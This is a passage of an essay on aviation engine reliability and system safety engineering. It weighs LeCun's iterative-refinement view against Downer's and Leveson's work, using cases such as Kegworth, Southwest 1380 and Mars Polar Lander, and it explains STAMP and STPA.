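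Engineers reach lower accident probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures. If an accident requires a valve to stick and its backup to fail in the same hour, and each event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the product is 1 in 10 billion. A manufacturer can test each part to 1 in 100,000, but the multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, which is much harder to test.

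The FAA and AIA data show how wrong it can be to assume that engines fail independently. At 0.3 shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours and about two hours per flight, both engines on an aircraft should fail by coincidence on about 4 in 100 billion flights. Turbofan aircraft with large modern fans made 314 million flights from 2001 to 2012, so the expected number of coincidences is about 0.01. The study counted more than a hundred cases in which two or more engines lost power. Many of these losses lasted only seconds and wouldn't count as shutdowns, so the comparison is rough, but the count is ten thousand times the expected number, which leaves little doubt that most had a shared cause. Birds, ice, bad fuel and empty tanks can affect every engine at once. The table of ETOPS risks above covers only coincidences, so it leaves out most of the ways to lose both engines.

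The FAA's engine safety rule, 14 CFR 33.75, states that the failure of certain single elements "cannot be sensibly estimated in numerical terms". For these parts, such as turbine disks, the manufacturer doesn't have to estimate the probability of failure. It must instead meet set requirements on materials, strength at excessive speed and the number of flights after which an airline must scrap the part.

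### Downer on why airliners are reliable anyway

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, starts from the problem that regulators demand failure rates no test or calculation can establish. Yet airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as their certification required, and the fleets have flown long enough to check this by counting crashes. If tests didn't provide the knowledge behind this reliability, it must have come from somewhere else.

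Downer attributes the reliability of jet engines to service experience combined with slow design change. Every test simplifies the world, and engineers have to judge which simplifications matter. Some of those judgements will be wrong, even when everyone involved is competent and honest. He calls the resulting failures rational accidents. One of his examples is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in 1988. Boeing had tested the fuselage for fatigue, but not on an old aircraft whose bonded joints had separated over years of short flights in salty air. Experience with large fleets reveals such mistakes, and because manufacturers change their designs cautiously, a lesson from one model usually still applies to the next.

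This account fits the early history of large turbofans. In 1972, Mangano and DeLucia found that the number of rotors throwing fragments equaled 12.3 percent of the number of engines in use for the Boeing 747's new engine, the JT9D, compared with 0.7 percent for the older JT8D. Pratt & Whitney made both engines and had plenty of experience by then, but the much larger JT9D had problems that this experience didn't cover.

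Later engines also show that lessons can fail to transfer. In the FAA and AIA data, aircraft with third- and fourth-generation engines lost power in more than one engine 106 times per 100 million departures, compared with 25 for the second generation. The comparison is uncertain because the newer group had only about 18 such events and airlines may report incidents on new aircraft more carefully, but designers still cannot assume that every kind of failure gets rarer with each generation.

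The Boeing 777 is a harder case for Downer. Boeing asked the FAA to approve it for 180-minute diversions on the day of delivery, before it had any service record, and the agency agreed. European regulators limited their operators to 120 minutes for the first year. Twin-engine flying over oceans has gone well since, so the American decision looks sound. It rested on extensive testing, but Boeing also had to show that the new aircraft did not have the faults of its earlier ones. The tests worked partly because decades of service had taught engineers what to test for. Downer is right that tests alone could not have justified the approval, but his argument could lead readers to undervalue the testing that supported it.

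Downer's argument implies that experience can't easily show how safe a technology is when there are few copies of it. Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, until one crashed near Paris in 2000. It had made fewer than 100,000 commercial flights, so its record before the crash could not have shown that the risk of a fatal accident was below about 1 in 33,000 per flight. He applies the same reasoning to nuclear reactors, which are too few, too varied and too dangerous for their operators to learn from a record of disasters.

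### What the cycle needs

Five conditions made it possible for engineers to improve jet engines by correcting failures:

- Most failures have to be survivable. Of the 334 turbofan shutdowns in 2012, FAA and AIA put 302 in the category with no safety effect and 31 in the next, with minor consequences. They could not classify the remaining one. A second engine kept the aircraft flying while the first supplied a lesson. Duane's 32-fold increase in failures would be unacceptable if each one killed people.
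- People have to notice the failure and explain it. Pilots rarely miss an engine that stops, and mechanics can take it apart afterwards. Even so, the cause remained unknown for 22 of the 196 rotor failures in 1972.
- The design has to stay stable enough for old lessons to apply. Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, which puts a gearbox between the turbine and the fan, burns less fuel but has worn out sooner than airlines expected. By late 2025, airlines had grounded or stored 636 Airbus aircraft with this engine, a third of that fleet, according to Aircraft Monitor, which cites Cirium data reported by Reuters.
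- There have to be many copies. FAA's 2007 rule gives the example of an airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day. One shutdown in a year puts it at 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, above the strictest limit, and the airline can't tell whether it has a problem or bad luck. An airline with a hundred such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit, and seven are enough to look for a pattern.
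- Tests have to resemble use. The makers of the CFM56 engine relied on static ground tests to show that its fan blades would not flutter, meaning vibrate in a way that feeds on itself. According to Leeham News' *Bjorn’s Corner*, flutter then broke blades in flight, including on the Boeing 737 that crashed near Kegworth in England in 1989 (where the crew also shut down the wrong engine). Engineers found the fix after testing the engine in flight.

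The CFM56 also shows how well the cycle works when the conditions hold. Its makers have delivered more than 34,000, and GE Aerospace's *Now That's a Reliable Engine* gives a shutdown rate of 0.003 per 1,000 hours or lower for two later versions. That is at most about one shutdown every 333,000 hours, so an average pilot will never see one. The figure comes from the manufacturer, but it agrees with the 2012 rate for the whole turbofan fleet.

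These conditions can conflict. An engine that rarely fails gives engineers few failures to learn from, so progress slows just as the remaining faults become rare and strange. Manufacturers partly get around this by studying smaller signs of trouble. GE Aerospace's *Our Commitment to Aviation Safety and Quality* describes how the company constantly monitors data from customers' fleets and analyzes 150 million flight records a year, so that engineers can act on a worn part before it stops an engine.

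### Whether engine makers have separate safety groups

The CFM56 is a joint product of General Electric and Snecma. LeCun named these two companies in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview when he said that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety. Taken literally, the claim does not match how these companies work.

In 2013 GE Aerospace introduced a safety management system, and by its own account it was the first aerospace manufacturer to do so. Under such a system, a company names people to find hazards, judge how serious they are and check that the corrections work. Employees can report safety concerns confidentially and without fear of punishment. GE and Snecma also sent engineers to the committee behind the FAA and AIA study, which collects engine malfunctions and grades them by the danger to the aircraft. Sarah Knife of GE co-chaired the committee, and Michel Hugues represented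 Snecma. Its members were doing specialised safety work, although they did it in an industry committee rather than a company department.

Under 14 CFR 33.75, an engine maker must also analyze the likely consequences of every failure that it can reasonably expect. It must show that hazardous effects are extremely remote, which the rule defines as between one in 10 million and one in a billion engine hours. Hazardous effects include debris that escapes the casing, an uncontrolled fire, toxic air in the cabin and an engine that the crew cannot shut down. An engine that simply stops counts as a minor effect. The FAA thus treats a stopped engine as a much smaller problem than one that cannot be shut down, although only the stopped engine would raise the in-flight shutdown rate.

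Regulators have since made safety management compulsory. European rules for companies that design and build aircraft and engines began to apply in 2023. The FAA adopted its own requirement in 2024 for companies that hold both the design approval and the production approval for a product. A senior executive must answer for the system, and named managers must run it. Neither regulator requires these managers to form a separate department.

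Much of LeCun's point still holds. The engineers who design a turbine blade also do most of the work that keeps it from breaking, and a safety office that could not change the design would be of little use. Shutdown rates had also fallen to about 0.3 per 100,000 hours by 2012, the year before GE Aerospace introduced its system, so formal safety management cannot explain most of the improvement.

But the design teams worked under regulators throughout those decades. This history supports LeCun if he means that safety work belongs inside the design effort, but not if he means that designers need no one else to check their work.

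## Engine-related accidents that reliable engines did not prevent

As engines improved greatly after the 1960s, accidents caused by debris from broken engines became much rarer, but accidents in which the crew mishandled a fairly harmless engine fault did not, at least up to 1996. LeCun's claim to Fridman that a better turbojet is also a safer one therefore needs qualification.

A crash near Raleigh-Durham in December 1994 led to the main study of these mishandled faults. The pilot of a Jetstream 31, a small propeller airliner, saw a warning light and wrongly concluded that an engine had failed. Fifteen passengers and both crew members died. The FAA asked the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) to look into similar cases. The AIA and its European counterpart, AECMA, brought together manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions, regulators and accident investigators. Sallee and Gibbons chaired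 the project, which reported in 1998.

### Minor faults that crews mishandled

The project collected events in which a single engine malfunctioned in a way the crew should have been able to handle, but the crew's response led to an accident or serious incident. It found 79 such events involving larger western-built jets between 1959 and 1996, of which 34 were accidents.

| What happened | Events | Accidents |
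|---|---|---|
| Crew rejected the take-off | 30 | 16 |
| Crew shut down or throttled back a good engine | 27 | 2 |
| Crew lost control of the aircraft | 14 | 12 |
| Other | 8 | 4 |

Most of the events (63 percent) began with a compressor stall, in which the airflow through the engine breaks down and reverses. At high power, a stall makes a bang as loud as a shotgun fired ten feet away. At least one captain thought it was a bomb and tried to stop on the runway when the aircraft was already going too fast.

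For each take-off, pilots calculate V1, the speed above which they should no longer try to stop. In every accident that followed a rejected take-off above V1, the aircraft would have flown satisfactorily had the crew continued. Flight recorders show that crews often decided to stop and acted on that decision within two seconds.

The faults that led to a loss of control were often hard to notice, such as a slow loss of thrust or a stuck throttle. The autopilot compensated for the imbalance until it reached its limit, and the pilots then had to take over an aircraft that was already difficult to recover. Shutting down a working engine rarely ended in an accident, probably because a crew with enough altitude can restart it.

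The rate of these accidents per departure stayed about constant from the late 1960s to 1996, although in-flight shutdowns became much rarer. Over the last five years of the study, mishandled faults accounted for 25 percent of propulsion-related hull-loss and fatal accidents among jets and turboprops (aircraft whose turbines drive propellers) combined, the largest share of any cause. They became the leading cause partly because engineers had made the previous one, uncontained failures, in which fragments escape the engine, rarer.

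The rate of accidents per flight that result from the crew's response to an engine malfunction is the number of malfunctions per flight multiplied by the share of malfunctions that end in such an accident. If malfunctions per flight fall to a tenth and the accident rate stays the same, that share must have risen tenfold. Sallee and Gibbons used this reasoning to conclude that crews had probably become more likely to respond wrongly when an engine malfunctioned.

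### Kegworth, 1989

Only one of the 27 good-engine events was fatal, and its description matches the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth, England, on 8 January 1989. The official account is *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990). The aircraft was flying from London to Belfast with 126 people on board and climbing through 28,300 feet when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine stalled several times, the aircraft shook, and the pilots smelt burning.

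The captain asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer said, "It's the le ... it's the right one," and only 19 seconds after the vibration began, the captain told him to throttle it back.

The shaking stopped just as the right throttle closed, so both pilots believed they had picked the correct engine. But they had also just disconnected the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, when it happened to have set the damaged left engine to slightly less power. This reduction allowed the left engine to recover from its stalls. About two minutes after the vibration began, the crew shut the right engine down.

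The crew had several chances to discover the mistake. The left engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but its pointer was small and neither pilot noticed it. Many pilots had learned to ignore such gauges because older ones were poor, and these two had not trained on the new instruments in a simulator. Many passengers and three cabin attendants saw fire or sparks from the left engine. The captain then announced that he had shut down the right one. The attendants later stated that they had not heard him say which engine, and no passenger told the crew about the discrepancy. Some minutes later, the captain began to review what had happened, but a message from air traffic control interrupted him.

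The left engine appeared to run normally at low power during the descent. When the captain increased power for the landing, the fan broke up further, and the engine lost thrust 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The crew could not restart the right engine in time. The aircraft struck a motorway embankment, and 47 passengers died.

A better test of the engine could have prevented this accident. The ground tests that missed the blade vibration used a special nozzle, which let the fan reach the necessary speeds without overloading the rest of the engine but changed the airflow through the fan. The vibration appeared only at high climb power above 10,000 feet. Trimble concluded that an instrumented flight test would have revealed it before the engine entered service, and recommended that regulators require such tests. This is the sort of correction LeCun has in mind, and it would have removed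 the fault that started the accident.

No engine test could have revealed that two qualified pilots would shut down the wrong engine. The right-hand engine, which they shut down, was fully serviceable, and the vibration gauge worked as designed. The error arose from the gauge's small pointer, a gap in training, a hurried decision and a coincidence in how the autothrottle behaved. Within about five months, the same fault broke fan blades on two more 737-400s, and neither crashed, so a broken blade was not enough by itself to bring the aircraft down.

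### Fewer failures, less practice

The vibration, noise and smell at Kegworth were outside the pilots' training and experience. Sallee and Gibbons found the same problem in many other events and blamed it partly on the reliability of modern engines. They estimated that a pilot would experience only 0.7 to 0.9 serious engine malfunctions in a career. If malfunctions occur at random, between 41 and 50 percent of pilots would never experience one. Engines have since become more reliable. At the 2012 rate of about 0.3 shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours, a pilot who flew twin-engine jets for 20,000 hours would have about an 11 percent chance of experiencing an engine shutdown.

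Pilots used to learn about engine trouble in other ways too. Many had started as the flight engineer, the third crew member, who watched the engines, and regulators required flight engineers to learn to recognise malfunctions. When airlines stopped using flight engineers, regulators did not extend this requirement to pilots. Fewer pilots came from the armed forces, where engine trouble was more common, and pilots at the large airlines were becoming captains after three to six years, down from 15 to 20.

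In simulator training, instructors usually simulated an engine failure by cutting the thrust suddenly, which taught pilots to control the aircraft afterwards but not to recognise what had gone wrong. Many simulators made the bang and shaking of an engine stall far too weak. The project found no adequate books or videos on recognising malfunctions in modern engines.

Practising engine failures in real aircraft was dangerous. Between 1959 and 1998, 30 jets had accidents while crews were training with a simulated engine failure, almost as many as the 34 accidents in which crews mishandled a real malfunction in service. Some of the training accidents caused nothing worse than substantial damage, but the comparison still suggests that airlines could not safely replace lost experience by cutting engines in flight. The project recommended moving this training to simulators.

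One part of the 1998 study does not fit well with the explanation that pilots had lost practice. It covered rejected take-offs above V1 in aircraft with engines from General Electric and its joint venture with Snecma. The number of these events grew in line with departures, while the share of alarming malfunctions that led to a wrong response stayed constant. If both findings are right, the rate of alarming malfunctions per departure (m) had not fallen for take-offs, even though the rate of in-flight shutdowns had, and the probability of a wrong response (p) did not need to rise to explain these events. Crew experience alone also made no apparent difference, but general experience is a poor measure of experience with failures, because a pilot can fly for decades without an engine failure.

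The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021), a "lessons learned" review by a team of manufacturers and regulators, extended the earlier work on rejected take-offs to 2018. It divided the number of take-offs that crews rejected above V1 by the number of startling engine symptoms at high speed on the runway, so that changes in engine reliability would not distort the result. This ratio peaked at one in five in the mid-1980s, averaged one in 500 for about ten years after 2000, and then settled at around one in 100.

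Regulators, manufacturers and airlines introduced training on rejected take-offs during the 1990s, and a package on engine malfunctions followed in about 2000. The team thinks this training probably helped, and that its effect faded as trained pilots retired and new ones arrived who had never seen the material. The timing fits this explanation, but the figures cover only one manufacturer's engines, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The latest rate is still a twentieth of the peak, so the benefit faded only in part.

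Pilots after 2000 had probably seen even fewer engine failures than those of the 1980s, but they were much less likely to make this mistake. Reliable engines deprive pilots of practice at handling failures, but this doesn't have to make them worse at it, as long as each new group of pilots gets that practice in another way.

### The severest events from 2001 to 2012

The FAA review also lists 43 engine-related events from 2001 to 2012 that destroyed an aircraft, killed or seriously injured someone, or left an aircraft without any engine power in flight. The team attributed 18 of these, the largest group, to crew error or to a crew's handling of a malfunction. Another 20 were power losses in more than one engine, which the team divided into smaller groups by cause: fuel problems, environmental conditions, and maintenance or other operational problems. Only two were uncontained failures.

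In some of the accidents involving crew error, the engines produced the thrust the pilots had set. After a landing in Russia in 2006, a pilot accidentally pushed one throttle forward, and the aircraft left the runway and hit buildings. In South America the next year, a crew left one engine at climb power after touching down, with a similar result. In both cases, that engine's thrust reverser, which redirects thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, was out of use. In 2009 the crew of a cargo jet in Africa never set take-off thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway without reaching flying speed.

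Safety also depended heavily on who operated the engines. The review labels the most highly structured operators, including some abroad, "Part 121", after the US rules for scheduled airlines. The team attributed some multi-engine shutdowns to maintenance or similar operational shortfalls, but none of these happened at the Part 121 operators, which flew a large part of the fleet. The comparison is not entirely fair, because older engines tend to end up with less structured operators, but the team expected the risk to grow as more engines moved to those operators.

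Poor maintenance could still matter at a Part 121 operator. In 2002 a jet in Asia descended into heavy rain and hail because its weather radar display had saturated, which made the worst part of the storm look like a gap. Both engines stopped. The crew tried to restart them, but a maintenance problem had drained the battery. The jet came down in a river, and one person died. The team classed this as an environmental event because the storm stopped the engines, but the radar display and the battery also contributed.

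The same list contains good evidence that better engineering helped. Of the 22 severe events with high-bypass engines, the kind with a large fan, 20 involved the two oldest generations, although newer designs made up most of the fleet. The team attributes this partly to better design and manufacturing, including changes that removed specific past faults, and partly to the way operators use older aircraft. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Manufacturers were also well represented on the team, and they have some interest in finding that the remaining risk lies with pilots and mechanics. Still, the near absence of newer engines from the list would be surprising if their design had not helped.

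### Southwest 1380, 2018

Engine failures can also kill people when the crew responds well. On 17 April 2018, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737-700 was climbing through 32,000 feet on its way from New York to Dallas when a fan blade in its left engine broke off at the root. In the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*, the US National Transportation Safety Board traces what followed:

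1. The blade hit the fan case, the strong ring around the fan, and broke into pieces.
2. Some pieces flew forwards into the inlet. The blow also deformed the fan case, and together they broke parts of the inlet away.
3. A fitting at the bottom of the engine carried the force of the blow into the fan cowl, the outer cover around the fan case.
4. The cowl cracked and its latches gave way, so large parts of it tore off.
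5. A latch part from the cowl struck the fuselage beside a window. The window came out, the cabin lost pressure, and a passenger died.

This time the crew secured the correct engine, and did so within 36 seconds, according to slides from the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019). The remaining engine kept working, and the crew landed in Philadelphia about 17 minutes after the failure. The other 148 people on board survived.

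The fragments travelled forwards at a steeper angle than in the engine's blade-release tests and did more damage to the inlet. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, a news report on the findings, the blade struck at the six o'clock position, while in the certification tests it had struck at twelve o'clock. This mattered because the bottom of the engine is close to the fitting that passed the load to the cowl. The cowl's design did not account for this load, and Boeing's calculations had underestimated the stresses in the cowl.

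Engineers could have discovered the steeper paths and the deformation of the fan case by releasing a blade at the six o'clock position in an engine on a test stand. They would have needed to fit the real cowl, or accurately model how it and the engine affected each other, to discover that the cowl would break apart. Even then, a test without a fuselage could not have shown a latch part knocking out a window. Because the most dangerous place for a blade to strike depended on both the engine and the aircraft, the NTSB recommended action on the 737's cowl and an assessment of whether other combinations of aircraft and engine have critical impact points.

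Better engine inspections alone might have prevented the accident. The crack had probably begun before the blades' last overhaul in 2012, when inspectors checked them with a fluorescent dye and missed it. After another Southwest 737 lost a fan blade in August 2016 and landed safely, the engine maker developed more sensitive inspections, using electric currents at overhaul and ultrasound on engines still attached to the wing. By August 2019 inspectors using these methods had found cracked blades in 15 engines. Iterative refinement worked well here, since any of those blades might have broken in flight. But nobody found the crack in this engine during the 20 months between the 2016 failure and the fatal one.

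### How much reliability contributed

Going by the short descriptions in the FAA review's list, at least nine of the 43 severe events began with nothing wrong with the engines. In four of these, the aircraft ran out of fuel. Another nine began with birds, hail, ice or sand. By this rough count, at least 18 of the events, or 42 percent, would still have happened with engines that never developed a fault of their own.

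Better engines could have survived some of the birds and ice, and by 2021 regulators had introduced or proposed stricter requirements for new designs. Such requirements change what an engine must withstand, not how often it meets its existing specification. An engine that is reliable under the conditions in its specification can still stop if it ingests a large goose.

Most of the remaining events began with a fault in or near an engine. Many also involved a crew mistake, and preventing either the fault or the mistake would have prevented the accident. Engineering could therefore have reduced the 25 percent share of accidents that the 1998 study attributed to mishandled faults. Sallee and Gibbons expected fewer malfunctions to reduce these accidents directly, but thought that such an improvement would be hard to achieve soon.

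Greater reliability did most to prevent accidents caused by uncontained engine failures. These failures were once the leading cause of propulsion-related accidents, but they accounted for two of the 43 most severe events from 2001 to 2012. Most of this improvement came from better materials, manufacturing and inspection, and LeCun can fairly claim it as a success for refinement. The rate of accidents involving mishandled malfunctions did not measurably fall up to 1996 as engines became more reliable, and the later improvement in rejected take-offs probably came more from training. Fewer engine faults could not have prevented accidents in which pilots misused a working engine or ran out of fuel. Leveson's theory treats such accidents as failures to control a whole system.

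## Leveson's account of safety as control of a whole system

### From missile silos to system safety

System safety is older than Leveson's work on it. American military engineers developed it after the Second World War in response to accidents that neither broken parts nor careless pilots could fully explain. Leveson (2020) tells this history in *Safety III*. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. Pilots got most of the blame, but many aeronautical engineers found this too simple and argued that manufacturers had to design safety into an aircraft, as they did stability and structural strength.

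Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. In the 1950s the Air Force rushed to build the Atlas and Titan missiles and their silos while it was still testing the missiles and training the crews. Within 18 months of its 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during tests. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, quotes an Air Force manual on one of these accidents. The designers had planned the counterweights on the silo's elevator only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that the crew would have to lower the fuelled missile after an exercise. The first time a crew tried, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. The explosion widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. The Air Force retired the missiles after less than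 two years of a planned ten because correcting all the faults that investigators found would have cost too much.

Nobody on these projects had system safety as a specific job. Every designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety, and many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until it was too late. LeCun attributes a similar arrangement to engine makers, and this history is a good argument against adopting it for a new and complicated technology. The evidence is imperfect because the schedule was also rushed and the propellants were dangerous. But two careful teams can easily both miss a fault like the elevator's.

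The Air Force published the first system safety specification in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract required a system safety programme. The Defense Department extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966, and a general standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969.

Reliability engineers start with a part and work out how often it will fail, whereas system safety engineers start with a hazard, such as a fuelled missile with nothing to hold it up, and look for every way the system could reach it, including ways in which no part fails. Their work begins while the system is still a concept. Leveson cites an estimate that, in the early phases of a project, engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety.

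System safety was also a reaction against what engineers call fly-fix-fly, which means flying a machine, investigating its accidents and correcting the causes. LeCun's iterative refinement is the same method. In 2003 Leveson listed it among the reasons why airliners are safe and, like Downer, attributed its success to slow design change. In 2020 she added that civil aviation now relies on it mainly for very new concepts. Her view is therefore consistent with much of LeCun's history, but she doubts that the method suits technologies that change quickly or whose first accident would be intolerable.

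### Why reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary

Leveson trained as a computer scientist and began working on safety when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about the software in a torpedo. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues against the assumption that accidents occur only when components fail.

A component can help cause an accident without failing, because the specification it follows may require something dangerous or leave out something that safety depends on. High reliability is therefore not sufficient for safety, and the same is true of a whole system. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that makes its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

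Reliability is not necessary for safety either, because engineers can design a system to enter a harmless state when a part fails. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable by definition, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong for the circumstances. At Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators contributed to an accident in 1979 by following their training.

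Airliners are evidence for Leveson's point, because a flight usually remains safe when an engine stops. A good system can therefore tolerate some unreliability, but reliability still matters because the flight then depends on the other engine.

Reliability and safety can conflict. Strengthening a pressure tank relative to its working pressure makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside may be higher and the damage worse.

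Leveson's definitions allow that a reliable system would also be safe if its specification were complete. But reliability is attractive mainly because engineers can measure it by testing a component against its specification, and such a test cannot show that the specification is missing a requirement. Someone has to find the missing requirement by thinking about how the components interact or by running them together.

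### Two accidents without a failed component

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed on Mars in December 1999. It was designed to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute, and software-controlled descent engines. The software had to shut the engines down as soon as the craft landed, to avoid damaging it, and relied on sensitive sensors in the landing legs to detect the landing. However, the legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement made the sensors produce false signals. This noise was normal and expected, but it was not in the software requirements.

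In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggest a reason for the omission. Under the original plan, the software would not yet have been running when the legs unfolded, so the noise may have seemed irrelevant. The software engineers later decided to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program received a signal that meant touchdown according to its requirements, and it shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Even if the lander had been at rest at that height, it would have hit the ground at about 17 metres per second, or 62 kilometres per hour, in Martian gravity. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct this sequence.

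The legs and the software both did what their specifications required. A longer-lasting sensor would have produced the same noise, and a second copy of the program would have made the same mistake. But engineers could have seen the problem on the ground if they had unfolded the legs in a test with the landing software running, as it would be in flight.

The other accident happened at an English chemical plant, and the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described it in the early 1980s. A computer controlled a batch reactor's flow of catalyst, which drove a reaction that gave off heat, and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which carried the heat away. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant.

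One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only started to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson points out that no component failed in this accident and that more reliable ones would not have prevented it. The low oil level was a minor fault, but it had no physical connection with the overheating. The emergency instruction is prudent when a plant is running steadily, but dangerous between adding the catalyst and reaching full cooling. To prevent the accident, somebody would have had to consider what "leave everything as it is" would do at each stage of a batch. The same applies to LeCun's proposed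 agent, which needs a safe fallback for when no plan passes its guardrails. Doing nothing is an obvious candidate, but it caused the release in this reactor.

### How STAMP explains an accident

Engineers traditionally describe an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, the tank bursts, and fragments injure somebody. On this view, engineers can prevent the accident by making one of the events less likely or by putting a barrier between two of them. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) includes such chains as a special case and also covers accidents like the two above. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, build the model from three concepts: safety constraints, the control structure and process models.

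A safety constraint is a limit on a system's behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard. The lander's descent engines had to stay on until the craft reached the surface. The chemical reactor's cooling had to keep up with the heat from the reaction. Constraints can conflict. The doors of an automated train must not open unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency, and designers have to resolve the conflict before they build the doors.

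The control structure consists of everyone and everything that enforces the constraints. In a typical structure, a legislature passes laws, a regulator turns them into rules, a company's managers turn the rules into procedures, and operators follow the procedures and give commands to automatic controllers, which move the machinery. Commands go down the structure, and feedback comes back up as instrument readings, incident reports, audits and inquiries. Leveson also counts insurance, professional culture and physical design as forms of control. A line on the diagram means only that one party can direct another, which may not obey.

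Dulac and colleagues apply this to Walkerton, a town in Ontario where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested water, and the private laboratories that took over had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries. Officials could still have intervened, but they no longer received the information they needed to know that they should.

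The third concept is the process model, which is a controller's representation of the thing it controls. It includes the current state, the relationships between variables and the ways the state can change. An operator has such a model in mind, and an automatic controller has one in its program. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces a lander accident to such a mismatch: the computer disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air because its process model has the spacecraft on the ground. Similarly, the Kegworth pilots' mental model placed the damaged engine on the wrong side.

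LeCun's agent fits this scheme well, with its world model as the process model and its guardrails as the safety constraints. He and Leveson agree that a machine should use a model and act within explicit limits, so their views are closer than their slogans suggest. But LeCun mainly describes the lowest controller. In STAMP, the controllers above it need their own feedback and the power to intervene, because the machine's model will sometimes be wrong and the machine may be unable to detect the error.

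STAMP also covers how control weakens over time. Dulac and colleagues trace this in the years before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Pressure to increase the launch rate led to more launches, their success raised expectations, and higher expectations increased the pressure. Meanwhile, budget cuts and schedule pressure reduced the work on safety. Accidents rarely follow such cuts immediately, so managers could take the lack of accidents as evidence that the cuts were harmless and make more. People can make the same mistake when they judge a new technology by a few years without a disaster.

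### What "emergent" means

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that arises from how parts interact and that people cannot determine by examining any part alone. A traffic jam is emergent because it depends on the number of lanes, the time of day and the choices of thousands of drivers, so inspecting every car on the road would not reveal whether one will form. An aircraft's weight, by contrast, is just the sum of the weights of its parts. An engineer can determine how reliable a valve is by examining it, but must consider the plant around it to determine whether it is safe. A regulator therefore cannot establish that a system is safe by approving its components one at a time.

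Accidents have causes that can be explained, even if safety is an emergent property. In *Safety III*, Leveson criticises the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel for suggesting that it may be impossible to explain what causes emergent outcomes. She replies that she can easily explain why a motorway in Seattle jams at rush hour, as long as she considers how the cars interact. Components still matter too, since a broken one can start an accident.

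Leveson's statements seem to conflict on whether engineers can predict an emergent property before an accident. The handbook says that analysts can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. In *Safety III*, she writes that engineers are building systems whose unintended behaviour they "cannot anticipate or guard against". The two statements are compatible if analysis finds many more of the unknowns than engineers found before, but not all of them.

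### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for anticipating such accidents. Leveson and Thomas explain it using the wheel brakes of an airliner.

In the first step, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. If the hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing, the constraint is that it must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time of touchdown. A hazard has to describe the state of the whole system. "Brake failure" doesn't qualify, because it names one cause and would lead the analysts to overlook others.

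The second step is to draw the control structure. The crew can brake by hand or arm an automatic brake controller, which commands the hydraulic brakes. Feedback includes wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. The analysts work out which feedback each controller needs by asking what information it needs to do its job, and this alone can reveal gaps. They can begin with one controller, one command and one thing under control, and add details as the design develops. STPA can start before anyone has the credible design that LeCun would wait for. Designers can use it to identify the constraints a machine would have to satisfy, but it cannot show that anyone is able to build such a machine.

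In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it |
| Given when unsafe | The controller brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The controller starts to brake too long after touchdown |
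| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The second type includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too weakly or more on one side. Every entry must state its context, because braking is appropriate after landing but not during take-off. The analysts assume the worst plausible surroundings. They keep an entry on the list even if an alert pilot would probably save the aircraft or a backup exists.

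The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller's program might be flawed, the controller might have a wrong process model because a sensor gave a misleading reading, or two controllers might each leave a task to the other. The analysts also look for cases in which the machine doesn't carry out a correct command.

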